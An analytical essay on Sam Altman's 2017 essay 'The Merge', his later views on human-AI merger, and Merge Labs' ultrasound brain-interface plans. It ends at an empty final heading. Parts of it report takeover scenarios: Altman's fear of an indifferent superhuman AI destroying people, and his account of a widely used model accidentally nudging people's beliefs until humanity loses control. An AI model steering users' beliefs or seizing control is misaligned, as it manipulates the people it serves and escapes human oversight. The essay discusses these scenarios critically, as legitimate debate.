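# Sam Altman's "The Merge" and the case for human-AI merger

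## What the 2017 essay argues

In *The Merge*, a short essay published in December 2017, Sam Altman argued that humans and machines have already begun to merge, and that a merger is probably the best outcome humanity can hope for once machines become more intelligent than people. At the time he was president of Y Combinator, a Silicon Valley firm that funds and advises startups, and a co-founder of OpenAI, a two-year-old non-profit laboratory that later made ChatGPT. Altman wrote the essay at the invitation of the publishing platform Medium and also posted it on his own blog.

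Superintelligence, which Altman mostly calls "superhuman AI", is AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its makers or users intend, or what is good for people. A brain-computer interface (BCI) is a device that reads signals from the brain, writes signals into it, or both. Working BCIs already existed when Altman wrote. A month later, The Economist (2018) described a man who used one called BrainGate to activate electrodes in his arms by thought. It also reported that over 300,000 people had cochlear implants, which turn sound into electrical signals and send them into the brain. Uploading is the hypothetical copying of a person's mind to a computer.

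"Singularity" has a less settled meaning. The blogger Alex Hudson defines it as the point at which machines improve so quickly that predicting the future becomes pointless. Truthdig's *Sam Altman's Dangerous Singularity Delusions*, a hostile article from 2026, defines it as the moment when AI begins to improve itself. Altman thought people had stopped using the word, partly because the prospect now felt uncomfortably real and partly because the word suggests a single moment, whereas he expected a slow process.

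### From extinction risk to merger

Altman came to the idea through fear of AI. His two-part post *Machine intelligence*, published in 2015 before OpenAI existed, described superhuman machine intelligence as probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. Such a machine might wipe people out without malice because it was pursuing some other goal and wanted resources they were using, much as people kill bacteria when they wash their hands. The second part was mostly a case for regulation by the United States and every other government. The merge appears in the last of its five proposals, as the most optimistic version of a long-term framework for living alongside such machines, and Altman adds that nobody needs to work it out yet. He also mentions uploading, as a way people might live forever in computers.

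By the autumn of 2016 the merge was no longer an afterthought. That September, in *Elon Musk on How to Build the Future* (Altman, 2016), Altman interviewed Musk, another OpenAI co-founder, who wanted a much faster link between the brain's cortex and the computers people already rely on. Musk said a person with such a link would be an "AI human symbiote", and that if everyone who wanted the link could have it, nobody would need to fear a dictator AI "because we are the AI, collectively".

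In October, *The New Yorker* ran Tad Friend's profile of Altman, titled "Adding a Zero" in print and "Sam Altman's Manifest Destiny" online (Lashinsky 2016, *Why Y Combinator Sam Altman Is Silicon Valley in a Bottle*). In a passage that Truthdig quotes, Altman told Friend, "The merge has begun — and a merge is our best scenario." He said that without a merge, either humans would enslave the AI or it would enslave them. He described uploading everyone's brain to the cloud as the "full-on-crazy version" and said he would love that.

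In the 2015 posts, Altman mainly feared a machine that was indifferent to people. In the profile a year later, he described two parties that each want mastery over the other. Merging is a fairly natural answer to that rivalry, but it is much less obvious why it would protect people from an indifferent machine.

In March 2017, nine months before publishing the essay, Altman repeated the rivalry argument at an event in London. MIT Technology Review's *The AI mind merge vision that Silicon Valley won't give up* reports that he listed three forms a merge could take: electrodes in the brain, uploading, or a personal chatbot for everyone that becomes "an extension of their world". He did not much mind which form it took, as long as the result was "not us versus AI".

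### The argument in six steps

Altman opens by reporting that people in Silicon Valley like to discuss the year in which humans and machines will merge, and that most guesses fall between 2025 and 2075. He does not adopt this range himself. It covers two very different outcomes, since the people guessing allow that rapidly improving AI or a genetically enhanced species might surpass humans instead of merging with them.

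1. The merge is gradual and began a few years ago. Phones tell people what to do and when, social media feeds determine how they feel, and search engines decide what they think. AI changes people, people improve the AI, and Altman calls the loop "co-evolution".
2. Probably nobody can stop this. Unless humanity destroys itself first, superhuman AI, genetic enhancement and brain-machine interfaces (another name for BCIs) are all going to happen.
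3. Two species that both want to be dominant will come into conflict, because only one of them can be.
4. Everyone should therefore want "one team where all members care about the well-being of everyone else".
5. So a merge is "probably our best-case scenario". Otherwise humans may turn out to be the "biological bootloader for digital intelligence" and then fade into a side branch of evolution. (A bootloader is the small program that starts a computer and then hands control to the main system.)
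6. All this will probably come sooner than most people think. Worldwide coordination is slow and the world needs it, so people should take the matter much more seriously now.

The list is in a more logical order than the essay, where Altman states the best-case scenario first and gives the reason afterwards. Steps 3 to 5 amount to a claim that merging would keep people safe, which critics dispute. The other three are claims about what is happening, what will happen and how soon, and each could be true or false independently of the others.

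### Two senses of "merge"

Altman writes that a merge could mean plugging electrodes into brains, or that "we could all just become really close friends with a chatbot". These are very different things. In the loose sense, people merge with AI when they come to depend on it for company, decisions and thought. In the physical sense, a device joins the brain to a machine. (Uploading, which Altman had brought up in 2015, 2016 and March 2017, does not appear in the essay at all, although Truthdig argues that it is what he was really getting at.)

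The evidence for a merge in the loose sense was decent in 2017 and is much stronger now. Torres (2026), a philosopher who opposes the whole project, concedes Altman's point in *The "Merge" With AI Has Already Begun*. Torres cites a survey by the non-profit Common Sense Media in which 72% of American teenagers used AI for companionship, and reports that ChatGPT has 900 million weekly users. Torres also asked a class of 350 students whether they knew of a classmate who had used a chatbot to produce an entire assignment, and two-thirds raised their hands. The show of hands is weak evidence, since many students could have had the same classmate in mind, but the broader dependence on AI is hard to deny.

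None of this shows that the physical merge has begun. A teenager's brain connects to the outside world in the same way whether the teenager confides in a chatbot or a diary. Truthdig makes the same complaint about Altman's wording, arguing that people who have formed intimate relationships with AI have not merged with it in any ordinary sense.

One reply is that the two senses lie on a continuum. Hyperdimensional's *Humanity's Next Leap*, a sympathetic essay from about 2024, treats writing as an early fusion of tool and toolmaker, because it made possible long chains of reasoning that nobody could have held in memory. On this view, the next stage of the merge may need only non-invasive devices, such as earphones that read brain signals. This is a reasonable use of the word, but if writing counts, the merge started thousands of years ago, and Altman's claim that "we are a few years in" loses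 most of its content. A continuum also doesn't guarantee that anyone will reach the far end.

Habit might lead people from phones to implants. The Center for Genetics and Society has republished a 2026 article about a speaker who predicts that a colleague will get the new technology first, and that others will hold out for a while, as they did with the smartphone, and then give in. This is at least a mechanism connecting phones to implants, but the product has yet to reach the office, and the article's writer sees good reason to doubt that a physical merger is imminent.

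Altman's own examples raise a further difficulty because they all involve software steering a person. He writes that the algorithms behind feeds and search "optimize for what their creators tell them to optimize for", that he finds them very hard to resist, and that he had become "extremely addicted to the internet" before making an effort to fight it. In a footnote he predicts that "attention hacking" will be this generation's sugar epidemic, and he reports being angry and unhappy more often while doing less about it. So by his account, in the first stage of the merge, companies' software works against the person using it. This is unlike a team whose members care about each other's well-being. Altman uses phones and feeds as evidence that the merge is under way, but he doesn't consider what they suggest about what it is like.

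Hudson replied on the day the essay appeared and denied that the merge had started. He said that political polarisation and distrust of experts had been growing for a long time, partly because of television, and that technology making some of this worse did not show a new kind of union. He also denied that using a tool, or deferring to one, counts as merging. If tool use were merging, he wrote, then "The Merge has already started in crows". His examples were a laser that measures a gap better than a tape does and a calculator that many adults trust with sums they could not do by hand.

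That part of the reply holds up well, but the rest is less relevant. Hudson proposed better signs of technical progress made without humans: machines that discover new materials, find algorithms that get more out of existing hardware, or design their own manufacturing methods. In 2017 he could observe that AI contributed little to writing software and had not sped up mathematics. Since then, AI systems have come to write most of the code at the leading laboratories and have proved famous open theorems. But this shows machines getting better at working without people, which is closer to the singularity than to the merge. Hudson drew that distinction at the top of his post, where he noted that Altman's version assumes "the machines will want to bring us with them".

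### Whether anyone could stop it

Altman bases his case for inevitability on one general principle, that scientific advancement "eventually happens if the laws of physics do not prevent it". He adds that only arrogance and a failure of imagination could lead people to think they will never build anything smarter than themselves. The second remark is a good argument that superhuman AI is possible, because human intelligence is on a continuum with that of other animals and there is no evident reason for it to stop at humans.

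Showing that something is possible does not show that it is inevitable. The principle says "eventually", so it doesn't tell us whether superhuman AI will arrive in ten years or five hundred, or whether brain interfaces will come before or after it. Technology also improves only if people work on it, as Musk told Altman in the 2016 interview, pointing out that civilisations have lost the ability to build pyramids and aqueducts. The computer scientist Jaron Lanier had already complained in Edge's *The Myth Of AI* about a rich and influential technical subculture that preached "historical determinism" about machines taking over from people. Believing in such a takeover can help bring it about if believers conclude that they had better build the machines first.

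Altman reasoned this way in private. In May 2015 he wrote to Musk that he had been wondering whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI, and that the answer was "almost definitely not". If it was going to happen anyway, he wrote, it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. The email is in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, and the plan it suggests became OpenAI. The claim here is about competition more than physics, because any one group that holds back will only hand the lead to another.

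That version is much stronger. Hyperdimensional argues that a hard global limit on AI would require governments prepared to use force anywhere in the world to police software that costs nothing to copy, a world body in control of every data centre, or the destruction of the data centres. These measures would be extremely difficult politically, but governments might one day decide to take them, and Altman knew of a small precedent. In the 2015 posts he cites SILEX, a laser method for enriching uranium, as a case where the state classified privately developed knowledge because of the risk to human life.

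The most consistent reading of the essay is that growing entanglement with AI is inevitable but a good outcome is not guaranteed. Hyperdimensional takes Altman to have thought the merge itself inevitable. But Altman also writes that humans will either serve as a bootloader or "figure out what a successful merge looks like", and nobody needs to figure out something that will happen regardless.

### How soon, and what there is to coordinate

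In 2015 Altman described superhuman machine intelligence as "probably still decades away". By the end of 2017 he expected it sooner than most people did. He reasoned that hardware and the number of smart people working on AI were both growing exponentially, and that "double exponential functions get away from you fast".

The mathematics is loose. If computing power doubles every two years and the number of researchers does too, the product of the two doubles every year. That is steeper, but it is still an ordinary exponential:

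$$e^{at} \times e^{bt} = e^{(a+b)t}$$

A true double exponential, such as $e^{e^{t}}$, requires the growth rate to keep growing exponentially. Altman mentions AI that works out how to build better chips for running AI, which could raise that rate, and in 2015 he had relied on software that improves itself. The argument depends on that feedback, because the two curves alone do not produce double-exponential growth.

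The forecast was a good one for AI, but the essay uses it to support a claim about the merge. Growth in chips and AI researchers is a poor guide to how soon anyone can connect a healthy brain to a computer, which depends on surgery, materials, clinical trials and whether people want it. If AI advances much faster than brain interfaces, superintelligence will arrive before a physical merge is available, leaving only the kind that happens through chatbots.

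The essay closes with an appeal for worldwide coordination, which seems to conflict with its claim that nobody can stop what is coming. Altman does not say in the essay what the world should coordinate on. The best way to reconcile the two is to suppose that he takes the arrival of superhuman AI as given and wants agreement on how it arrives, who controls it and on what terms. His earlier statements fit this reading. The regulation he proposed in 2015 was meant to "slow down the bad guys and speed up the good guys", because he thought the first superhuman system would matter a great deal. Governments would watch for groups training such systems. Past a certain point they would allow development only on computers cut off from any network, and they would require a human to approve each round of self-improvement. In 2016, according to The New Atlantis, he told *The New Yorker* that OpenAI was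 looking for a way to let people across much of the world vote for members of a board that would govern AI.

So the two claims are compatible, but reconciling them weakens the first. A regulator that could require human approval before each round of self-improvement could also withhold it. If the world managed the coordination Altman asks for, it would have most of what it needed for a long delay, and "cannot be stopped" would be true only if governments were weak and divided. A world able to hold superhuman AI back for some decades would also have a third option besides the two he presents, merging and fading away.

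## What Altman has said since

Since 2017 Altman has continued to say that the merge is under way and gradual. He has mostly stopped giving the essay's reason for wanting it, that humans and superhuman AI would otherwise fight for dominance. When he discusses how people can live safely with superintelligence, he now tends to talk about alignment and making AI widely available. He has not necessarily abandoned the essay's argument, though, and he has shown a personal interest in both uploading and brain interfaces.

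### Nectome

The essay left out mind uploading, but Altman discussed it three months later in MIT Technology Review's *A startup is pitching a mind-uploading service that is "100 percent fatal"* (2018). The article described Nectome, a company then in Y Combinator's startup programme, which preserves brains chemically in the hope that scientists will one day scan them and run them as computer simulations. The brain has to be fresh, so Nectome planned to pump embalming chemicals into the arteries of terminally ill customers while they were alive, under general anaesthetic. Altman was one of 25 people who had joined a waiting list by paying a refundable $10,000 deposit. He was pretty sure that minds would be digitised in his lifetime, and said, "I assume my brain will be uploaded to the cloud."

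Torres writes that Altman has signed up with Nectome to have his brain uploaded when he dies, and that he is "already taking steps to become an AI himself". This goes well beyond the 2018 reports, which establish only that Altman expected uploading to work and paid for a place on Nectome's waiting list. The company had no way of uploading anyone, and Korosec (2018), in *MIT Ends Contract With Nectome, the 100% Fatal Brain Freeze Startup*, pointed out that even its storage service was not yet for sale. Y Combinator, where Altman was president, put $120,000 into Nectome, the same amount it gave every startup it accepted. *Less Dead*, Nectome's more recent account of its method, still describes preservation with a view to future revival.

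Altman's timing was optimistic even by the standards of the field. The neuroscientist Ken Hayworth, whose foundation had awarded a prize for the technique behind Nectome, said that mapping the connections in a brain might be possible in 100 years. Uploading of this kind also couldn't put humans and AI on the same team, as Altman wants the merge to do. If superhuman AI arrives while a customer's brain is in storage, the customer won't be part of that team, and whoever is in charge by then will decide whether to revive them.

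Altman continued to worry about extinction. Torres quotes him as saying in 2023 that the bad case for AI is "lights out for all of us". But *Don't expect more of AI than it can do, says Sam Altman*, an undated World Economic Forum video made after ChatGPT's release, presents a much milder picture, in which AI gives people more capacity and they still make the decisions.

### "The merge happens slowly"

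Altman (2025) wrote in *The Gentle Singularity*, a blog post from June of that year, that "the singularity happens bit by bit, and the merge happens slowly". This nearly repeats the first step of the argument in "The Merge". He also repeated the claim that superhuman AI is coming soon, and he began the post with "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started." Nothing can return from beyond a black hole's event horizon, so Altman presumably still thought that nobody could stop the process.

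Altman mentions brain interfaces in a passage on what AI might help scientists discover by 2035. He suggests that a breakthrough in materials science one year might lead the next year to "true high-bandwidth brain-computer interfaces", meaning ones that carry a large amount of information per second. He expects many people to go on living much as they do now, but writes that "at least some people will probably decide to 'plug in'".

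In 2017 Altman thought everyone should want to be on one team. In the later post, he treats physically merging with AI as a personal choice that many people will decline. If a conflict between species were still the main danger, those people would be exposed to it, and he doesn't discuss what would happen to them.

More importantly, if good brain interfaces require very advanced AI, then the AI will come first, and it will have to be reasonably safe before anyone can use the interfaces. A later physical merge might be useful or enjoyable, but it can't get people safely through the arrival of superintelligence.

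In the post, Altman suggests that the industry should first solve alignment, so that AI systems reliably act on "what we collectively really want over the long-term", and then make superintelligence cheap and keep it from being too concentrated in any person, company or country. This safety plan does not include merging, so it replaces the essay's fifth step. Alignment is supposed to ensure that AI systems never have goals people would object to, whereas a merge was supposed to remove the conflict by joining the two sides.

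By 2025 Altman was using social media feeds as a small-scale example of misaligned AI, because they exploit "something in your brain that overrides your long-term preference". In "The Merge", he had cited the same feeds as evidence that the merge had begun.

### Reading thoughts and losing a friend

In August 2025 Altman and other OpenAI executives had dinner with ten reporters in San Francisco. Axios' *Sam Altman* (2025) reports that he was interested in starting a brain-computer interface company, probably separate from OpenAI. He wanted to think something and have ChatGPT answer. Sources' *Altman taps leading researcher for BCI startup Merge Labs*, whose writer was also at the dinner, reports that he added, "Maybe I want read-only." He thought the implant made by Musk's company Neuralink kills neurons, and he ruled out having anything sewn to his brain that would do that.

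A read-only interface detects brain activity but does not alter it. It would speed up the flow of information from Altman to ChatGPT, but the answers would still reach him through his eyes or ears. The device would therefore be closer to a very good keyboard than to a union of two minds, and much less than the essay's "electrodes into our brains". Altman is one of the best-known advocates of the merge, so if he won't accept an implant that damages tissue, few other healthy people are likely to.

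The essay's other form of merger, becoming "really close friends with a chatbot", had just been tested by accident on a large scale. A week before the dinner, OpenAI had launched GPT-5 and immediately cut off access to older models, including GPT-4o, to which some users had become deeply attached. Platformer's *My dinner with Altman* calls the response the largest user backlash in the company's history. One Reddit user, quoted by Roytburg (2025) in *Sam Altman admits OpenAI 'totally screwed up' its GPT-5 launch*, wrote, "I literally lost my only friend overnight with no warning." OpenAI restored GPT-4o as an option within days.

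Altman told the reporters that "way under" 1% of users had unhealthy relationships with ChatGPT. It had about 700 million weekly users, so 1% would be 7 million people, and a tenth of that would be 700,000. Torres cites a study that found a much higher figure, with 28% of Americans having had an intimate or romantic relationship with AI. The two figures measure different things, since the study was not limited to ChatGPT or to unhealthy relationships.

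Altman was right in 2017 that people can become close to a chatbot. But he wanted a team whose members all care about each other, and these friendships were not like that. A company owned the chatbot and could withdraw it without warning, and users got it back by complaining, as customers do about any product. Altman felt "not an ounce" of grief over GPT-4o, and he wanted to avoid a situation in which people in fragile mental states "get exploited accidentally". Friendship with a chatbot was one of the essay's two forms of merger, and he was now treating its most intense version as a safety problem. Milder friendships might still be fine, but it is hard to see how they would prevent a war between species.

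(Two months earlier, in *The Gentle Singularity*, he had also written that people are "hard-wired to care about other people" and "don't care very much about machines". The GPT-4o users are a counterexample, at least in the short run.)

### Co-evolution as a danger

Altman revised his view in October 2025, when the economist Tyler Cowen interviewed him on stage for *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence* (2025), an episode of Conversations with Tyler. Altman said that most people who think about AI safety worry either that bad people will use AI to do harm or that a misaligned AI will take over the world on purpose. He found it scarier that "the AI models accidentally take over the world", a possibility he thought got very little attention.

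In the scenario he had in mind, a large part of the world talks to a single model. As the model learns from the world "in this continually coevolving process", it picks up a tendency to nudge people towards some belief. Neither the model nor the company intends this. Each conversation might have only a slight effect, but the effects would all point the same way, and the people influenced would produce some of what the model learned from next.

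This is the loop from the essay's first step, where AIs "affect, effect, and infect us, and then we improve the AI". In 2017 Altman offered it as a sign that the merge had started, and he thought a merge was the best outcome available. Eight years later he described the same loop as a way for humanity to lose control. Nobody fights for dominance in this scenario, so the essay's third step doesn't apply, and a closer bond with the model makes things worse because the model influences people through that bond. If he is right, the loose kind of merge is itself a source of risk.

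Cowen was not very worried. "I find people pretty hard to persuade, actually," he said, speaking as a professor, and Altman replied, "I hope you're right." Cowen's experience is relevant, but a professor is one voice among many, and students know when someone is trying to change their minds. Altman had said earlier in the conversation that a tenth of the world would use ChatGPT that week, and that users often rated it their most trusted product from a big technology company. If a model persuaded one in a hundred of those users, who would number about 800 million, to adopt some view, that would be 8 million people.

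The mechanism Altman described is plausible, but he offered no evidence that any such shift had happened, and nothing in the conversation shows how large the effect is likely to be. His scenario also assumes that the whole world talks to "this one model". Several competing models with different quirks would pull people in different directions.

By August 2026 Altman was presenting co-evolution as something to hope for. "Society and the model will evolve together," he told the podcaster David Senra, according to SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman voices fears that control of AI could be centered* (2026), which took this to mean that social choices should steer AI. In the same interview he admitted that he had expected much more disruption soon after GPT-4 appeared in 2023, and that organisations change more slowly than models do. That weakens the essay's last step a little, because the technology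 has come quickly but society has become entangled with it more slowly than he expected.

### Tools and entities

In his public writing in 2026, Altman has described AI as a tool and emphasized human agency. As early as February 2025, he had called artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that can tackle complex problems at human level in many fields) "just another tool" in one sense, but added that in another sense this time looked different. In an untitled blog post from April, Altman (2026) called AI the most powerful tool yet for expanding human capability and wrote that control of the future "belongs to all people and their institutions". The post describes a struggle for dominance between people. He compares the wish to be "the one to control AGI" to Tolkien's ring of power, and proposes sharing the technology so that nobody has the ring. Later that month, Altman (2026) wrote in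 *Our principles* that AI would give people "more capability and agency".

On May 1, Altman posted on X that OpenAI wanted "to build tools to augment and elevate people, not entities to replace them". Torres argues that this conflicts with the essay, because until very recently Altman had made clear that he did not expect humanity to exist in its current form for long.

The context makes the post weaker evidence than Torres suggests. Neowin's *Sam Altman says OpenAI doesn't want to replace you with AI* reports that Altman was writing about employment and went on to say that "jobs doomerism" was probably wrong in the long term. A promise about jobs is weak evidence about the fate of the species. Torres also misreads the essay in one place, writing that by Altman's own account people will be enslaved and then eliminated, and that this is his "best-case scenario". The essay uses that phrase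 for the merge, and in 2016 Altman described enslavement as the result of not merging.

One could reply to Torres that the essay was about augmentation all along. It presents the merge as a way for humans to avoid being a mere bootloader, so "not entities to replace them" fairly describes its aim. Dean Ball, who wrote the Hyperdimensional piece and now works at OpenAI, reads the essay in roughly this way. He finds it hard to imagine people keeping their "collective grasp on the world" without new technologies, including a faster fusion of humans and machines.

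This reading fits electrodes and chatbots, but it is hard to reconcile with the essay's line that "we will be the first species ever to design our own descendants". It also fits poorly with what Altman said about his own brain three months later, since a simulation running in a data centre is not obviously a person with a better tool.

Torres makes a stronger case about what AI is. The essay's third step requires a rival that wants to be dominant, and a tool doesn't want anything. If AI will only ever be a tool, there is no conflict for a merge to prevent. If it could become a rival, OpenAI's preference for tools does little to rule out a conflict, because according to the essay's second step somebody will build superhuman AI anyway. Altman's statements from 2026 don't settle whether AI could become a rival. OpenAI's *Built for broad benefit*, which TechRadar's *Entirely automating everything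 is not the future we want* attributes to Altman and the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, calls for powerful systems to remain "subject to human control", which is a reasonable requirement for either a tool or a potential rival.

Altman returned to the subject of human control in November, saying, "I want people to have the agency over the future." *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, 2026) quotes the remark and presents it as a rebuke to Anthropic, OpenAI's main rival, where some employees reportedly believe that humanity should safely hand authority to superintelligent systems. Altman did not name the company. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called it "absurd" to suggest that he wanted to surrender human free will and said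 that AI should remain subject to "legitimate democratic processes".

If Altman's forecasts are right, human agency will be harder to keep than the slogan implies. He told Cowen that an AI would someday "clearly" run OpenAI much better than he does, and that it would be "shame on me" if OpenAI were not the first big company with an AI chief executive. According to Fortune (2026), he predicted in March 2026 that presidents, chief executives and top scientists would eventually be unable to do their jobs without relying heavily on AI. He could reconcile these forecasts with the November remark by distinguishing running an organisation from deciding what it is for, and *Built for broad benefit* says that AI should not replace "human judgment about what matters". But a president who can't do the job without AI will also find it hard to overrule the AI's advice, and Altman's fear of accidental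 persuasion applies to presidents too.

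## Brain-computer interfaces and the Merge Labs bet

Altman bases his case for merging on rivalry between humans and AI, and gives no engineering reason to prefer an implant to a chatbot. Elon Musk gave one in 2017 when he was explaining Neuralink, arguing that people exchange information with computers far too slowly and need more bandwidth. Merge Labs, which Altman co-founded, is trying to provide that bandwidth without pushing electrodes into brain tissue.

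### Musk's tiny straw

The blogger Tim Urban set out Musk's argument at length in Wait But Why's *Neuralink and the Brain's Magical Future*. Musk told him that people with phones and laptops are already cyborgs, but that their connection to these devices narrows to a "tiny straw". Output was the worst part, and it had been getting worse as people switched from typing with ten fingers to typing with two thumbs. Musk thought a direct neural interface should improve on this "by many orders of magnitude". He also complained that language loses information, because a speaker compresses a thought into words and the listener has to guess what the speaker meant. He thought two people with brain interfaces could skip both steps.

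Musk is clearly right that thumbs are slow, but his argument also assumes that we think much faster than we can type with them. Urban's article contains a reason to doubt that. It describes a graph by the neuroscientist Moran Cerf that puts thinking at 30 bits per second. A very fast typist manages about 10, on an estimate explained below. If both figures are right, a perfect interface would only triple the typist's output.

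Musk expected healthy people to be getting implants within eight to ten years, or between 2025 and 2027. MIT Technology Review's *With Neuralink, Elon Musk Promises Human-to-Human Telepathy. Don’t Believe It* replied, "And I say it's not going to happen." That skepticism has held up so far. In early 2026 Neuralink's implants were in people with paralysis or ALS, a disease that destroys the nerve cells controlling movement, according to Core Memory's *OpenAI and Sam Altman Back A Bold New Take*.

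### Who is paying for Merge Labs

Merge Labs launched in January 2026 with $252 million in seed funding. Three of its six founders, Altman, Alex Blania and Sandro Herbig, come from business and know each other through Tools for Humanity, the company Blania runs, which is behind the identity-verification project World. The other three are scientists: Mikhail Shapiro, a professor at Caltech, and Tyson Aflalo and Sumner Norman, who co-founded Forest Neurotech, a non-profit that built ultrasound interfaces.

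Blania told Core Memory that he had come to see such a device as "equally important as AGI itself", because it would let people use very capable AI to imagine and understand more. This argument for enhancement would apply equally if AI posed no threat. Bloomberg Law's *Altman's Merge Raises $252 Million to Link Brains and Computers* (2026) describes a less optimistic expectation among investors, that advanced AI will leave people willing "and perhaps compelled" to augment their brains.

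The round valued the company at roughly $850 million, according to press reports that TechInformed cites. If that figure includes the new money, the investors together bought about 30% of Merge. OpenAI invested the most, according to a source quoted in TechCrunch's *OpenAI invests in Sam Altman’s brain computer interface startup Merge Labs*. OpenAI also agreed to work with Merge on AI models for scientific research.

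Altman runs the largest investor in a company he co-founded. OpenAI's *Investing in Merge Labs* (2026) gives an ordinary commercial reason for the investment, which is that brain interfaces could become a natural way for anyone to use AI. On the conflict of interest, OpenAI wrote only that Altman was a co-founder "in a personal capacity". This means he was not representing OpenAI at Merge, but it does not show who at OpenAI approved the investment and agreed the price. OpenAI did not mention a recusal or a board review, and did not disclose the terms.

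According to SiliconANGLE (2026), the Financial Times reported in August 2025 that Altman would not put his own money into Merge. But founders usually receive shares without paying for them, and if Altman holds any, OpenAI's investment made them more valuable.

In May 2026 the House Oversight Committee (2026) wrote to Altman about potential conflicts of interest, citing reports that he had proposed that OpenAI invest roughly $500 million in Helion, a nuclear fusion company. He had personally invested $375 million in Helion, and the deal would have raised its value more than sixfold. The House committee asked for documents about an audit committee that OpenAI's board reportedly created to review such conflicts after Altman's brief dismissal in 2023. The letter does not mention Merge, so it is not evidence that anyone mishandled that investment. But it does suggest that OpenAI had a committee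 responsible for reviewing the investment, and a short account of what that committee decided would answer most of the obvious questions.

### How the device would work

Merge disclosed only an outline of its first approach. With the likely gaps filled in, it goes roughly as follows.

1. A gene therapy carries genetic instructions into neurons. Merge would not tell Core Memory how it planned to get its proteins into the brain, but this is the obvious route.
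2. The neurons use the instructions to make molecular reporters, which are proteins that make a cell's activity visible to an outside instrument. Neuroscientists already do this in animals with proteins that glow, and Shapiro's laboratory has been developing equivalents for ultrasound. The best-known candidates are gas vesicles, air-filled protein shells that some microbes use to float and that scatter sound strongly.
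3. An ultrasound device sends sound waves into the brain and records the echoes. When a neuron's activity changes, its reporters scatter sound differently, and the echo changes too.
4. AI software translates the pattern of echoes into a guess about what the person intends. OpenAI expects the signals to be "limited and noisy", so the software would have to adapt to each user.

Ultrasound is attractive because it could cover more of the brain than electrodes do. Electrodes work best beside the neurons they record, so surgeons have to choose one region, such as the part of the cortex that controls movement. The deeper the electrodes go, the more tissue they can damage, and scarring weakens the signal over time. Current implants reach a few millimetres down. Norman says ultrasound can image large parts of the brain, perhaps all of it, while resolving details of about 100 microns, a tenth of a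 millimetre.

Those figures describe what ultrasound can do in favourable conditions, and Merge has yet to show a device that achieves them together in a person. A cube of human cortex 100 microns across contains a few dozen neurons, so even at this resolution the device would mostly see small groups of cells. Fine resolution is also hard to combine with depth. Ordinary ultrasound cannot separate objects closer together than about one wavelength, and the wavelength $\lambda$ depends on the speed of sound in tissue, $c$, and the frequency, $f$:

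$$\lambda = \frac{c}{f} \approx \frac{1540\ \text{m/s}}{15\ \text{MHz}} \approx 0.1\ \text{mm}$$

Sound at 15 megahertz fades quickly in tissue, and the skull blocks most of it. At 1 megahertz much more gets through the bone, but the wavelength is 1.5 millimetres, fifteen times longer, which makes the resolution coarser. This is presumably why Merge's first device might sit on the dura, the membrane just outside the brain. Surgeons would still have to open the skull to place it, and a device worn outside the head would come later, if at all.

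Gene delivery may be an even bigger obstacle. No existing gene therapy spreads widely enough through the brain, and Core Memory estimates that producing enough for one adult would cost hundreds of thousands of dollars or far more. The genes must also reach the right cells. Neurotech Reports lists expression in the wrong cells as a concern for a closely related technique, controlling neurons with ultrasound. A paralysed patient might accept these risks. Even if nothing sharp enters the brain, "less invasive" is a slightly odd way to describe the product to a healthy buyer, because it permanently alters the genes at work there.

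All of this concerns reading the brain, which would satisfy Altman's stated preference for a read-only device. Using ultrasound to write signals into the brain is a separate problem, and Shapiro says only that it is potentially possible and that an active field is working on it. In April 2026, the Salk Institute (2026) announced a US government award of up to $41.3 million for one version, which uses proteins to make chosen cells sensitive to ultrasound. The project aims to treat disease and still has to work out how to bring the method into clinical use.

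Merge co-founder Blania expects the work to take "many years" and says there is still a lot of scientific risk. Il Sole 24 Ore's *OpenAI sets out to compete with Neuralink's 'brain chips'*, citing a report in Nature, puts the technology decades away.

Merge's main announcement since then has been a hardware deal. In September 2026 Butterfly Network (2026), which makes ultrasound scanners built around a chip, agreed to license its technology to Merge for several years. Merge will pay fees up front and at milestones, buy hardware, and probably owe royalties if it ever sells a product. Butterfly becomes Merge's only supplier of this kind of chip but can still license the chips to others. Constantin (2026), in *‘The pieces are finally in place’*, reports that Bridge Neurotech, which wants to read the brain with ultrasound and no surgery, raised $13.5 million in October and will also use Butterfly's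 chips. The deal should save Merge from having to invent a scanner, but it doesn't bring the reporters, the unusual part of Merge's plan, any closer to working in people.

### What has worked in people

The best results in people still come from electrodes. Ashlee Vance's cover story for LIFE describes Noland Arbaugh, the first person to receive a Neuralink implant, who can move a cursor with his mind. This is life-changing for someone who is paralysed, but it would not be a good reason for someone who can already use a mouse to get an implant.

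Implants that decode speech are more impressive. *An Accurate and Rapidly Calibrating Speech Neuroprosthesis* (Card et al., 2024) describes a man with ALS who received an implant from a team at the University of California, Davis. Its 256 electrodes recorded from the part of the cortex that controls the muscles of speech. When he tried to speak, software identified the sounds he was attempting and turned them into text, drawing on a 125,000-word vocabulary. It got about 97.5% of words right over several months, and he held conversations at about 32 words per minute. Ordinary conversation runs at around 150, so the implant restored a good part of the ability he had lost but was still slower than healthy speech.

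Interfaces can also write to the brain, in a limited way. Jiang (2026) notes in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* that stimulating the cortex to produce sensations of touch has helped people control a robotic arm. Writing in a skill would be much harder. A pianist's ability depends on the pianist's own hands, muscles and trained corrections, so copying cortical activity from one person to another would not transfer it. Jiang leaves open whether an interface could write facts or concepts directly.

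Ultrasound is well behind. Researchers have used it to image brain activity in people who had part of the skull removed, by tracking the extra blood that flows to active neurons. Aleph's *Ultrasound imaging of the brain* (2026) describes an attempt to image the brain through intact bone. Aleph, a startup whose method doesn't need Merge's gene therapy, infused a volunteer with microbubbles, tiny pockets of gas that doctors already use to improve ultrasound scans. The bubbles were sparse enough for software to locate the centre of each one to within much less than a wavelength. Over four minutes, the software collected millions of these positions and combined them into a 3D map of the brain's blood vessels. Aleph believes this is the most detailed map ever made of a living human brain through the skull.

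The image is lovely, and it gets around the wavelength limit described above, but it shows blood vessels and the flow through them, not thoughts. It also takes four minutes to build up, which is too slow to follow a sentence as someone forms it. Aleph's real goal is to track blood flow without bubbles, but then the signal is weaker and the technique that made this image so sharp no longer works. Blood flow also lags a few seconds behind the neurons. Merge's reporters are supposed to avoid that delay by responding to the cells themselves, which is the best argument for accepting the gene therapy.

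### Ten bits per second

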